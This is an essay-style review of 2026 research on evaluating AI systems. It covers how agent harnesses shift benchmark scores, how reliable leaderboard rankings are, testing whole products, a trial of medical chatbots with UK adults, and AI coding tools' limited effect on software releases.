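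*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 simulated work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six of the seven harnesses, but Kimi-K3 ranked ninth with Claude Code and tied for third with OpenCode. Each model ran only once in each harness, and the highest and lowest of its seven scores would probably differ by a few points even if the harnesses were equally good. The smaller gaps may therefore mean little.

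Yao and colleagues also used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model and tested the choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all the models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, a modest benefit for users who need finished work.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. They ran every combination four times on each task. The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

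| Model and type of task | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, software repairs | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3, software repairs | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| MiniMax M3, planning with long inputs | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7, multi-day workflows | 58.7 | 70.4 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

On the software repairs, MiniMax led DeepSeek by 31 points with OpenCode and trailed it by 6 with Codex CLI. With only 45 repair tasks, chance could explain the 6-point difference but not the loss of the 31-point lead. On the planning tasks, MiniMax even beat GPT-5.5, which scored 76.0, when both used Codex CLI.

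Kimi's low scores are harder to explain. All 400 of its attempts with Codex CLI ended normally and produced something that the benchmark could grade. In 40.5% of attempts with Pi CLI and 6.75% with Codex CLI, the model's reasoning included a planned action, but its response contained neither a command nor any text. This never happened with the other two harnesses. The affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones with the same harness, so something other than these empty responses must have lowered nearly all the scores.

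Other studies found that the harness matters much less than the model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness. After accounting for differences between benchmarks, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst harnesses were 0.087 apart. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long research and development tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. The harness mainly affected how consistent their results were from run to run.

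These findings are compatible. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so the differences between models were large. Their harness figures are also averages, in which opposite effects partly cancel. For MiniMax, switching from OpenCode to Codex CLI lowered the score on software repairs by 32 points and raised the score on planning by 66. The average gain of 17 doesn't show how much the choice matters for each kind of work. A buyer can probably ignore the harness when choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but not when choosing between two similar models.

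### Why more tasks don't settle a model ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how far its rankings can be trusted. They define reliability as the share of relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between whatever the evaluator wants to rank. A value of 1 means that all of it does, and 0 means that none does. If an evaluator ranks models on a benchmark with an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability is

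M / (M + P / h)

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, P is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and P are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.8 with four, however many tasks are added. An evaluator who wants to rank complete agents can count P as a real difference between them, so reliability approaches 1 with enough tasks.

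Across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the estimated reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Using more varied tasks would help more if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

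The estimates for models are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For the web tasks on which Claude and OpenAI models did better with different harnesses, the estimated agreement between the harnesses' model rankings was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The main conclusion, that a leaderboard can be a reliable guide to which agent to buy without reliably showing which model is better, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

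### Testing models and testing systems

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a way to compare AI with human abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Their reasons are that developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, that its parts may not be separable, and that testing the model alone would be a poor guide to how the system performs in use.

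They acknowledge that, on this view, a model seems more intelligent when it has a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a test of memory for historical events, its score reflects its ability to search. This is why they would sometimes restrict tools, though they leave the decision to the designers of each test. People who take the test for comparison should have the same tools as the AI system.

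The same problem affects tests of single stages. Suppose an evaluator asks a screen-operating agent to count the icons in a screenshot, and the agent writes a program that counts them. The answer is correct, but the evaluator learns little about the model's vision. This is a problem for someone who wants to improve that vision, but someone who wants to know whether the agent can do office work can treat the program as a legitimate part of the system.

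*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, focuses on deployed products. It points out that the same weakness can have different consequences in different settings. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might issue the wrong refund.

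The guide recommends testing a product through the same access that its users have, with its real filters, memory and tools, but isolated from live services. Test cases should resemble the work the product does. For a system that writes medical notes, for example, evaluators should use summaries of consultations, not multiple-choice questions. When the product does badly, component tests and logs can show what to repair. If private data leaks, engineers need to know whether it escaped through a tool or in the final answer, because each leak needs a different safeguard.

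### A medical adviser and its users

Even a realistic test of a product can leave out the person typing the questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, included users by running a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. For each one, they chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that influenced their choice.

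The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group provided 600 responses. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on a list compiled by four other doctors.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often the models named a relevant condition, both alone and in conversations with participants, and how often they chose the right course of action alone.

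| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, even though the model could identify the conditions almost perfectly. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Having a chatbot made people worse at identifying conditions, as the group without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

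The user is part of the first and last stages of this system, describing the symptoms to the model and then deciding what to do with its reply. Information was lost at both points. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 29 percentage points lower in the conversations than in the test of the model alone, and at least another 31 points lower in the final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

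The second loss is partly due to how many conditions were counted at each stage. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants listed 1.33, so a conversation had more chances to include a correct one. But the participants also weren't good at choosing between the suggestions. About 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in the final answers. A chatbot that explained which suggestion was most likely, and why, might have helped.

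Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases an exam score above 80% corresponded to a score below 20% for people using the model. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores for the ten situations were unrelated to those of real participants. Their choices of action also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, they chose correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

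Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms could prevent some of the first loss. Greater medical knowledge alone would hardly help people identify the conditions, since the old models could already identify them. It might help people choose a course of action, because the models alone were right about that in only 49% to 65% of cases. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or they might be too anxious to describe them well.

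### More code, fewer extra releases

An organisation is an even wider system. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete code as a developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. However, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those who didn't.

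Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat exaggerates the difference. The study includes no estimate of the effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The 140% increase is probably the better comparison, and is still far larger than 30%.

The researchers attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI mostly speeds up writing code, but people still have to review changes, test the product and prepare it for release. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time a release takes. If AI makes that part 2.4 times as fast, the total time falls by 23%, and the team can make 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could make only 67% more. The 40% is an assumption that happens to fit the result, so this calculation shows only that a bottleneck could produce such numbers.

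There are other possible explanations. AI tools may write more code for the same feature, so activity would rise more than progress. Each release may contain more than it used to. Developers may also use AI for small projects they never intend to release. Hiring more reviewers would increase releases if a bottleneck in reviewing is making finished changes wait longer for approval, but it would help much less if the extra code is merely wordier.

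Demand may also matter. The number of new apps in four popular app stores has grown since early 2025, but downloads and user reviews have not grown to match. The researchers infer that many of the new apps have few or no users. They suggest that developers still have to test and refine an app until people want it, which would be another bottleneck. But people may not want many more apps, in which case faster testing and releasing wouldn't help either. A company that measured only its developers' coding activity would miss both problems.

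### Transfer, attribution and prediction

The main objection to testing with wide boundaries is that the results are hard to apply elsewhere. The medical trial involved three particular models, ten situations and members of the British public. A hospital that wants to give its nurses a newer model can't use the trial to predict how well the nurses will do with it. Wide tests also take time. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after they finished collecting data, and developers had released many new models by then. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results for deployed systems are difficult to compare and calls for shared standards for reporting them.

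Counting the software and the user as part of the system also makes it harder to attribute a result to a particular part. The participants' final answers don't show whether they described the symptoms badly, received bad advice or ignored good advice. Similarly, a single pass rate doesn't show a developer which part of a coding agent to improve, so Gorinova and colleagues want scores for the agent's parts.

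A narrow result may transfer easily without predicting anything that matters to the user. Anyone can repeat the exam questions with the same models and get similar scores, but those scores did not predict that people would do worse with a chatbot than without one. Kimi K2.7's score of 70.4 with OpenCode would be equally misleading to someone who planned to run the model in Codex CLI. Narrow tests are still useful for rejecting models, because one that can't identify a condition from a complete description is unlikely to identify it from a partial one.

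Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by keeping the wide boundary and changing one part at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with models and harnesses. In the medical trial, researchers could measure what the chatbots added by comparing their users with the group that had no chatbot, and the saved conversations showed where information was lost. A follow-up could give two groups the same model but, in one group, require it to ask five questions before offering advice. If that group did better, the developers would have learned something about the interface that they could test with the next model, though the size of the benefit would probably change.
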